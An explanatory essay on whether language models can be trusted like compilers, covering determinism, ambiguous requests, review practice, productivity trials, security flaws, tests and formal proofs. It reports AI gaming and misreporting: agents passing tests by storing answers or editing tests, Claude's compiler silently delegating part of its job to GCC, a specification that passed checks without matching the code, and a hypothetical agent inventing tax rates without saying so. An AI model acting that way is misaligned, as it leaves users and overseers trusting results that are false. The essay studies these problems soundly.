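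The computer scientist David Parnas had heard promises of automatic programming throughout his career. In December 1985, while arguing that nobody could build reliable software for the proposed US missile defence system, he called it "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". In the oldest paper on the subject that he knew of, from the 1940s, Saul Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible. Gorn's system was an assembler. The programmer wrote a code such as CLA, and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. People later used the phrase for FORTRAN and ALGOL.

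Assemblers and compilers both worked, which could encourage advocates of AI-written code, but programmers using these tools still wrote exact instructions, only fewer of them. Parnas thought that a system given a problem instead of a method would usually produce a "woefully inefficient" program. That judgement is now out of date, because language models often write perfectly usable programs from requests that describe no method. They are therefore more than the next high-level language in Parnas's sense, which makes the success of earlier high-level languages weaker evidence about them.

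In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) quoted Parnas's remark and added that the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it", a difficulty that better translation can't remove.

### Does it matter that models are random?

A request in English would have to work much as source code does for the comparison with compilers to hold. Source code has at least four useful properties:

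- The same source gives the same object code.
- People can judge the object code against a definition of the language.
- A small edit to the source has a predictable effect.
- People keep the source as the program.

Critics usually start with repeatability, or determinism. Trail of Bits considers it the fundamental difference between AI and a compiler, because the same prompt often produces different code on a second run. The essay treats determinism and faithful translation almost as one thing, but three thought experiments show that a tool can have one without the other.

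If a compiler translated every plus sign as a minus sign, its object code for `SUM = X + Y` would store 3 when X is 5 and Y is 2. Nobody should rely on such a compiler, even though anyone who rebuilt the program would get the same object code, bit for bit.

A generator could fill memory words at random until it has a program, which a checker would release only after proving that it meets an exact specification. The checker may reject good programs but never approves a bad one. One run might produce code that fetches X and adds Y, while another fetches Y and adds X. Nobody can predict which, but either would be safe to run unread if the specification is right. The scheme is hopelessly slow, since there are 2¹⁰⁸ ways to fill three of the 704's 36-bit words. A language model's guesses are far better, but the guarantee in this example comes entirely from the checker.

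Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, tried the third case on a real model. The software that runs a model has a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance goes into picking each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Reusing the same sequence of random numbers also makes the output repeatable at higher temperatures. Vando asked a small Llama model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot and got the same sentence on every run with either method. With neither, the sentence changed. Vando acknowledges that small variations in how a provider runs a model can still change the output. Even with perfect repeatability, a model could give the same wrong answer every time.

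Determinism is therefore neither sufficient for trust nor strictly necessary. Compilers aren't always deterministic. In *I hate compilers*, xena points out that C programs can include the date and time of compilation. Vando imagines a compiler that chooses registers at random and argues that it would be just as useful as an ordinary one.

It would be slightly less useful in practice. Repeatable output makes a compiler error easier to reproduce and fix, and Wheeler's check for tampering depends on it. With models, randomness matters mainly when somebody generates a program again. A file doesn't change after a model has written it, so a team that has checked it doesn't need the model to produce the same file again.

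In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies to critics that engineering is all about combining unreliable components. That is a fair answer to a complaint about randomness. Suppose three models each get one task in ten wrong, independently of one another, and the team takes the majority answer. At least two models will be wrong on only 2.8% of tasks. But voting helps only if the mistakes are mostly independent and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, which people may not have done for a request written in English.

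### One request, two programs

Suppose a shop gives a model this request: "Take 10% off orders over $100. Members get another 10% off." One reasonable program adds the percentages together:

```
def price(total, member):
    percent_off = 0
    if total > 100:
        percent_off += 10
    if member:
        percent_off += 10
    return total * (100 - percent_off) / 100
```

Another takes off the first discount and then calculates the second on what is left:

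```
def price(total, member):
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 90 / 100
    if member:
        total = total * 90 / 100
    return total
```

| Order | Discounts added | Discounts applied in turn |
|---|---|---|
| $120, not a member | $108.00 | $108.00 |
| $80, member | $72.00 | $72.00 |
| $120, member | $96.00 | $97.20 |

Both programs do what the request says, and testing only the first two orders would reveal no difference between them. Both also give members the second discount when the first doesn't apply. But "another 10%" could mean that members get the second discount only on top of the first, in which case a member's $80 order should cost $80. Yang and colleagues could find compiler errors by comparing the output of several compilers because the C standard defined what each test program should do. The request here is ambiguous, so comparing the two programs can't show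 which one is wrong when they disagree, or whether they are right when they agree about the $80 order.

Keles argues that this problem would remain even if a model never made a mistake. "Give me a note-taking app" describes an enormous number of possible programs, and the model has to choose how to store the notes, handle errors and keep the data secure. Compilers also make choices for the programmer, such as where in memory to put things, but a language definition limits those choices. Keles finds no such limit on the choices a person gives up by programming in English.

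Vando makes the point with Java, whose specification runs to 892 pages. If a Java program doesn't behave as specified, the Java tools contain an error that somebody can fix. When a model picks the wrong discount, the request may be the only thing to fix. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, calls production compilers "artifacts of a software community". A language definition helps that community agree on what counts as an error and share corrections, whereas a shop that corrects its discount rule improves only one program.

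This is a better argument against the analogy than determinism, but critics can overstate it. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer, and all three produced a Python function that does the same. The essay counts this as a change of meaning, because Python integers can grow without limit while C leaves overflow undefined. But the translation is correct under the compiler definition of refinement, because it gives the same result wherever C defines one, and any result is allowed where C doesn't. It would cause trouble only if the original programmer had relied on behavior the C standard doesn't guarantee, as felix-gcc did.

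People can also make a request more exact. The shop could include "Add the two percentages together before taking them off", and a model can ask about the discounts before it writes anything, which an ordinary compiler can't do. Vando objects that a prompt with exact rules starts to look like a programming language, so the person is back to writing code. That's roughly true of the discount, where the exact request is nearly as long as the program, but it's less true of sorting. "Return the same numbers in ascending order" is exact and doesn't specify how to sort them, while a fast sorting program may run to hundreds of lines. Brooks listed sorting among the few areas where generating programs from a description already worked well, but he regarded such neat cases as exceptions.

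### Editing the request and keeping it

Suppose the shop began with the program that adds the discounts together, and now wants to raise the first discount to 15%. Someone changes only that number in the request and has the model write the program again. The price of a member's $120 order should fall from $96 to $90. But if the new program applies the discounts one after the other, the price will be $91.80, because the model also changed a rule that nobody had asked it to change.

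Compilers can surprise people too, since a small edit to the source may rearrange much of the object code or make a loop run more slowly. But the language definition still determines how the edit changes the results, at least in a program that follows the language's rules. Programmers can also trace instructions back to the source. *Walking around the compiler* describes Compiler Explorer, a website that shows source and compiled code side by side and, where possible, highlights the parts that correspond. No comparable mapping connects the word "another" in a request to particular lines of a program.

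Coding agents avoid most of this trouble by editing the existing program instead of starting again, so the request is no longer the program. Das (2025) observes that when people fix a bug with a model, they give the generated code back to the model, which changes it slightly. With a compiler, this would be like throwing away the source code and patching the object code from then on. Teams generally keep the code a model wrote but may lose the conversation that led to it, in which case any decisions made along the way are recorded only in the code.

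A team could keep its requests instead. *LLM as compiler* (2025) proposes that people write a specification and that a model turn it into code they never need to see, perhaps in a language closer to assembly than to Python. The proposal depends on new tools that would give people confidence that the code meets the specification, so it is much stronger than the historical argument and hardly needs the history. The specification would also have to record every decision that matters, including those people make only after seeing the program run. If the shop fixes its discount rule in the code and forgets to update the specification, the next version generated from it may bring the old rule back.

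Hiding the code would also remove a fallback, because someone who distrusts a model's Python can still read it and work out exactly what it does. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, written when ChatGPT was new, calls readable source code the "repository of determinism" that makes debugging possible. The blog.ploeh.dk post *does code quality still matter* (2026) points out that programming languages exist mainly for human readers, so languages designed for models might replace them if people stopped reading code. Its author suspects that badly structured code could still cause trouble in such a language, but admits nobody knows.

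### A contractor instead of a compiler

Managers have always relied on programs they couldn't read. They asked for what they wanted in ordinary language, a programmer filled in the gaps, and they judged the result by using it. On this view, a model is more like a colleague or a contractor than a compiler. This comparison fits ambiguous requests much better, and it gives advocates a stronger precedent than FORTRAN because the practice is as old as programming.

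Trail of Bits uses the comparison to argue for more checking. It recommends treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer who is seeing the program for the first time. The author maintains Vendetect, a tool that looks for plagiarised code. A user whose copy crashed asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, rewrote the function and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files in the user's project whose names differed only in capital letters, which the user's Mac treated as the same name. The original function worked correctly, since its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times.

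This is one incident with a model from 2025 or earlier, and an agent could have noticed the mistake by running Vendetect's own tests, which failed on the new version. But the incident illustrates a kind of mistake that compilers don't make, because working out why a user is unhappy isn't part of a compiler's task.

Reviewers also look for more than errors in a colleague's work. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) relays David Poll's argument that code review mainly answers the question "Should this be part of my product?" Nobody needs to ask that about object code, since a compiler doesn't add features, but a model asked to add a discount might also add a form for entering coupon codes. In *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive*, Pan (2026) warns that teams who think of a model as a compiler tend to drop review, restructuring and design documents together, because compiled output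 gets none of them.

But a model isn't quite like a contractor either. Managers could accept a contractor's program unread partly because somebody else had read it. The programmer who wrote it usually understood it, and colleagues may have reviewed it. If it fails, the manager can ask the programmer why it works as it does, and the contractor has a reputation and perhaps a contract at stake. Under StrongDM's own rules, no person reads the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software.

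People who have stopped reading the code give more specific reasons than either analogy does. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security program that analyses bash and PowerShell commands. It has been in production for months, and he rarely reviews its AI-written code. He credits a narrow and detailed task, thorough verification and quick feedback, and thinks most projects lack these conditions. It probably also helps that bash and PowerShell already determine what a command means, so the program's answers can be checked against the shells' behavior as well as the request. A shop's discount rule has no such reference until someone at the shop decides what "another 10%" means.

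## How reliable AI-written code is and how much of it people check

By late 2026, language models were writing most of the new code at some of the companies that build them. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. On an average day in the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic does not define "contribution", which could mean a line or a whole set of changes, or say how much of Claude's code people change before it is used.

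Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, put Claude's share of the code merged (added to the main copy of a program) in May at more than 80%. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that measure is comparable with the one in the prospectus, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Anthropic warned in June that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

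Anthropic makes the tool and its staff know it unusually well, so other companies probably use it less. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports Google's April 2026 figure that models generated 75% of its new production code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public source code, about 29% of repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026, according to research cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). That same month METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits, or saved changes, at about 4%. Both numbers can be true because a repository counts as a user even if agents write only one of its changes, and Claude Code is only one of the agents.

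### What developers say they trust

The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveys programmers every year. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
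| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four kinds of trust to get 87%, compares this with 31% in 2025, and calls it a huge increase. Much of the increase probably comes from the change in answer options. The 2025 survey asked about accuracy, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% the year before. A programmer who finds the tools useful but checks everything might well have said in 2025 that they didn't trust the tools' accuracy, but in 2026 could pick the first answer in the table. Our World in Data also cautions that the respondents are not a random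 sample, because people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey.

Few respondents describe trusting AI output the way programmers trust compilers. Nearly half trust it only if they can check it. The 23% who trust it for many tasks come closest to relying on it unchecked, but fewer than a third of them would trust it for important decisions. Even they may read the code, and the question covered all AI output, not just programs.

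The way programmers use AI tools fits these answers. They have adopted the tools faster than they have come to trust them. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Most use them to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot the systems that customers depend on. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) describes agents as among the top tools for writing and testing code, but says developers still use manual checks to decide what reaches production.

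### Passing tests and getting merged

The best-known test of coding ability is SWE-bench. It gives a model the source code of an open-source project and a real bug report, and the model has to change the code to fix the bug. The fix succeeds if it passes the project's automated tests. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years.

A benchmark score can be too low or too high. OpenAI found coding benchmarks with tests that were too strict because they had been written to check one particular change, so they could reject a different solution that was just as good. Holberton and Parker had a similar problem with their FORTRAN tests, where a failure sometimes meant that the test was wrong. Tests can also be too lenient and pass a patch that the project's maintainers would reject.

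METR (2026) measured how often that happens. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by five models without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tasks people had screened, and the patches covered 95 tasks. To measure how inconsistent reviewers are, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of these.

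METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for instance, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed those tests.

Not all of those patches were wrong. Maintainers often rejected them for code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and such code may run perfectly well. Other patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests missed it. Those are the failures that matter to someone who wants to run the code without reading it. Maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that one person's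 approval is a fairly noisy sign of quality.

METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. Other conditions made the test easier. METR told the reviewers to overlook missing tests, and the tasks were small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, is now several generations old. The models improved quickly even within the study. The oldest passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and the newest on 63. By June 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own, having been worse in late 2025. Maintainers would therefore probably refuse well under half of passing patches today, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models.

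Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds in its employees' daily work. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This measure is closer to real work than benchmarks are. But a session with an error that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success, and reading the code is supposed to catch such errors.

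Anyone who doesn't read the code also depends on the agent's account of what it did. Suppose an agent can't find a shop's table of tax rates and writes the program with plausible rates instead. The program runs and its results look reasonable. If the agent mentions the missing table, the shop can correct the rates in a minute. Otherwise, somebody has to find the error in the code or in the shop's financial records. A compiler, by contrast, normally stops with an error message when it can't find a file it needs.

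### Defects and security flaws in real projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* cites a finding by Pearce and colleagues that roughly 40% of completions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable in security-relevant situations. According to Blake, the security company Veracode found in 2025 that AI-generated code passed its security checks 55% of the time.

Neither figure is an error rate for everyday code. Pearce and colleagues picked situations where a flaw would matter, much as Yang and colleagues tuned their random programs to stress compilers. Veracode sells security testing, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The percentages also need a human comparison, because programmers write insecure code too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two studies of people programming with AI help reached partly conflicting conclusions.

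Researchers are now looking for better comparisons in real projects, where they must first find out which code a model wrote. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used the labels that five coding assistants leave in a project's change history to identify their commits in more than 6,000 GitHub repositories. The researchers could then check which problems each commit introduced or fixed and follow those problems over time. The labels are reliable where they exist, but they miss code that a programmer copied from a model and saved under their own name. *Not All Agents Are Equal* compares changes by five agents with human changes in the same repositories, so that a badly maintained project affects the results for both. The comparison could still be skewed if teams give agents the easier jobs. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing human and agent implementations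 in a controlled experiment, but it covers fewer and more artificial cases.

An agent can also pick up flaws from the code around it. Before writing anything, it usually reads the existing program to learn how things are done there. Suppose a C program stores customers' names with the line

`strcpy(name, input);`

which copies text into a fixed space without checking that it fits. An attacker could send a very long name and overwrite the memory next to it. If an agent has to add a field for addresses, the obvious way to match the existing code is to write the same unsafe line again. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested for this in real C and C++ projects, at places with known memory flaws of this general kind, and its title gives the result. The researchers worry that each flaw becomes a template for new ones.

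This is in tension with what METR's maintainers wanted. They marked patches down for ignoring a project's conventions, so training a model to follow those conventions would presumably please reviewers. If the conventions are unsafe, that training would also produce more unsafe code, which would look familiar to the people checking it.

### Productivity trials

Managers mostly want to know whether AI saves time once people have checked and corrected the code. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

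METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones took part, submitting more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

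Both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR doesn't trust the estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

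A made-up example shows how much a trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, METR sees 70 hours fall to 63 and reports a saving of 10%.

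METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It also thinks AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed the same data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a large saving, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. This suggests the developers' predictions were somewhat informative, but the analysis can't account for the tasks they never submitted.

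More recent evidence comes mainly from people's own estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Developers elsewhere report much smaller gains. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

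The reported savings shrank while the models got much better, which is odd. People who use AI every day may have forgotten how long the work used to take, or employers may now expect more, so the saved hours went into extra work. Some of the work may also have shifted to whoever checks the code. The two polls had different respondents and different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but neither measured the time saved.

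METR's trials are better designed than any comparison from the 1950s because METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for, while the Service Bureau Corporation compared FORTRAN jobs with different jobs in assembly language. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is a reason to be more sceptical of the FORTRAN user who guessed that 47 statements had saved him days of coding. But General Motors counted debugging and recompiling in its costs, while METR measured only the time to finish a task, which leaves out the work of maintaining the code later. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their work differed between tasks with and without AI.

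The second trial also had the problem that Ryckman described at General Motors, where comparisons became impossible once programmers with FORTRAN took on larger programs. Developers in the trial told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents. In both cases, the new tool had spread so far that hardly any ordinary work was left to compare it with. This is decent evidence that people find the tool valuable, but it doesn't show whether they can safely stop reading the output.

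### Whether people still read the code

Little public data exists on how long people spend reviewing AI-written code or how much of it they merge without looking. StrongDM forbids human review, but one company's rule doesn't show what others do. Google's engineers "approve" the code its models generate, and Anthropic's increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work, according to the prospectus. These descriptions don't establish how carefully the engineers check the code, since someone can approve a change after studying it for an hour or glancing at the summary.

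Reviewers at Anthropic probably can't have kept up with the new code by reading it carefully. If a colleague needed 15 minutes to review an engineer's average daily output in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take more than 11 hours. Some of the new code, such as long lists of test cases, may be easy to skim, but it would have to be very easy to make up the difference. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it can merge, and in June it expected human review to become the bottleneck if people couldn't read code as fast as Claude wrote it.

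Other teams have the same problem on a smaller scale. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams complained of pressure on reviews and worried about reliability. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) presents the 2025 findings of DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, and also treats code review as a bottleneck. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a summary of the DORA report, Sev (2026) writes that AI adoption increases both the amount of software teams deliver and the instability of delivery, and that AI makes it tempting to commit huge blocks of code at once. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* calls reviewing agents' output "largely infeasible".

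More code can mean more faults even when the code gets better. If a team merges 45 times as much code and cuts its faults per line by two-thirds, it ends up with 15 times as many faults.

People might stop reading AI-written code because they have seen good results or because they can't keep up, and the two look the same from outside. Anthropic has some evidence of good results, since its staff had to correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often over the year to June 2026, even on the hardest tasks. Reading less is a sensible response, at least for changes that are easy to undo. But the complaints about bottlenecks describe people who would like to review the code properly and don't have the time. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", which doesn't sound like well-founded trust.

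Reviewers who are too busy to read carefully find fewer errors, so a team that counts only the errors found in review may wrongly conclude that the model has improved. The team could instead pick some of its unread changes at random and have a person study them carefully. If 200 such changes contain no serious fault, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of its unread changes have one (roughly 3 divided by 200). That may be good enough for an internal tool. To establish a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the team would need about 30,000 changes without a serious fault, which is too many to read by hand.

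Programmers in the 1970s couldn't have read all of their compiled code either, but this did them little harm because thousands of other people were running their own programs through the same compiler.

### Errors that occur in only one program

Suppose 60 companies each merge ten AI-written changes a day, and one change in 1,000 contains a subtle error. One of the companies will merge an error about every two days. If a compiler fault spoils one program in 1,000, the first company to track it down can report it, and the compiler's makers can fix it for all 60. But if a model gets one company's discount rule wrong, correcting that rule doesn't fix the different errors in the other companies' code. Each AI-written program has only its own users to find its faults, and a program written for one office may have very few users.

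Errors in AI-written code are also often hard to trace to a fault in the model. Programmers can debug the code itself in the usual way, because it behaves as reproducibly as any other program. But the model may produce correct code when given the same request again, which leaves its developers with no obvious fault to repair. A compiler's developers can usually rerun the compiler on the source code that failed, find the faulty rule and add the case to their tests.

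Some AI errors recur across models and projects, though. The five models in Churilov's study invented many of the same package names, and agents that copy unsafe code may do so in many projects. Developers can train a model to make such errors less often. METR found that the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which presumably helped everyone who switched.

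The improvement applies only to new code. When a compiler's makers fix a fault, programmers can correct every affected program by recompiling the same source code. A better model doesn't fix the programs an older one has already written unless somebody uses it to look for their faults. That work is at least getting easier. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

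## Tests and machine-checked proofs for AI-written code

People who can't read code as fast as models write it may still have good reason to run it, if something reliable has checked it first. If a checker released only correct programs, those programs would be safe to run even if they came from a generator that filled memory with random instructions. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because a proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann would rather see a proof that AI-written code is correct than have people review the code, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code, with all its bugs.

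The check has to be independent of whatever wrote the code and cover what the user cares about. Suppose a model takes the shop's "another 10%" to mean that the two discounts should be added together, and writes a test that a member pays $96 for a $120 order. Its program will pass. If the shop wanted $97.20, the test can't reveal the program's mistake because it contains the same one. A test based on last year's receipts could have exposed the mistake, because the model didn't produce them. But if no member spent more than $100 last year, the incorrect program would still pass that test.

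### A C compiler built by agents

An experiment that Anthropic published in February 2026 had unusually good independent tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Each copy repeatedly picked a task, worked on it and merged its changes with the others', with nobody supervising. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had a compiler of about 100,000 lines, for just under $20,000 in usage charges. That is about 20 cents a line, not counting Carlini's time or the years of work other people had put into the tests.

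Carlini spent most of his effort on those tests. He writes that the agents would work on whatever problem the tests defined, so the tests had to be nearly perfect or Claude would "solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites, including one that GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler. The right answers therefore came from the suites, not from Carlini or Claude. The new compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites. The agents had no internet access, though the model had probably seen much of GCC's source code in training.

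The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real project. Carlini therefore had the new agents compile real software too. Their compiler could build several databases, the video software FFmpeg, the game *Doom*, and the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could take a different failure, but the kernel was effectively a single test. All 16 agents kept running into the same error and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it failed, the program switched some of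 them back to GCC and tried again. With one faulty file among 1,000 suspects, halving the selection each time would find it in about ten builds. The agents could then look for different errors in different files, although some pairs of files failed only in combination and took more work to find.

The compiler had serious shortcomings. It could not build every project, and its own assembler and linker (which joins pieces of object code into one program) were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. New features often broke old ones. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower code than GCC with all optimisations off. IBM's customers in 1957 would have cared most about that slowness. Carlini had assigned one agent to make the compiled code efficient, so the slowness wasn't simply due to neglect.

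Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner also thought that translating and rewriting existing programs was becoming a natural job for AI. Such work is easier to check, as the C compiler was, because the new program's output can be compared with an existing program's. A team that is moving an old payroll system to a new language can run both versions on the same employees and investigate every difference. C also has a published standard, long-established test suites, several mature compilers and a vast amount of software to test a compiler on, while hardly any new program has even one of these resources.

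Anthropic has released much stronger models since the experiment. They might well overcome some of these shortcomings, but they would still need tests to check whether they had.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

Training that reinforces outputs for passing tests favours any program that passes, including one that doesn't do the job. If the tests for a squaring function use only the inputs 2, 3 and 5, a program can pass by storing the answers 4, 9 and 25. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them so that its program passes.

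Claude's C compiler contains a mild example. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the kernel limits the code for that mode to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. The agents never fixed this, and the finished compiler calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. Linux starts, so a test that checks only whether it starts will pass. Carlini disclosed the substitution, but somebody who looked only at the test results would have credited the new compiler with GCC's work.

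*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep the copies in agreement. Claude produced more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little in common with how etcd's code works. Such descriptions from leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

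None of this shows how often current models game the tests in ordinary programming jobs. Trail of Bits recommends tests that check whether the code does what it is supposed to do, not just whether it crashes. Teams can also make gaming harder by keeping some tests hidden, preventing the agent from changing the others, and generating new inputs for each run when a reference program can supply the answers. New inputs can catch code that only stores the expected answers, such as a table of squares that has no entry for 7.

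### What a proof adds

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input if someone can state exactly what the program should do. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into its implementation, its specification and its proof. The proof shows that the implementation meets the specification, so it does not catch mistakes in the specification itself.

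Take a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Someone might specify that it must return a list in ascending order. In Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, that looks like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires each number in the result `r` to be less than or equal to every number after it. The program always returns an empty list. Dafny can prove that this meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers to compare.

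The specification also has to connect the output to the input. Requiring the same numbers to appear in both isn't enough, because a program could still drop duplicates.

| Specification | Results it allows for the input [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | [ ], [1, 3], [1, 3, 3], [8, 9] and many others |
| In ascending order, with the same numbers appearing | [1, 3], [1, 3, 3], [1, 1, 3] and others |
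| In ascending order, with each number appearing as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

The last version needs one more line, `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how many times each number occurs. With that line, Dafny rejects the program above, and any program that meets both conditions sorts correctly.

A sorting program with a valid proof of correctness may still be useless if its specification doesn't limit running time. The program could try every possible order until it found the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion orders a second it could run for 77 years.

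### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take far too much work for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026).

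The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each library has one or more harnesses, small programs that pass generated input to it. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as it can, but no fuzzer could try all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes.

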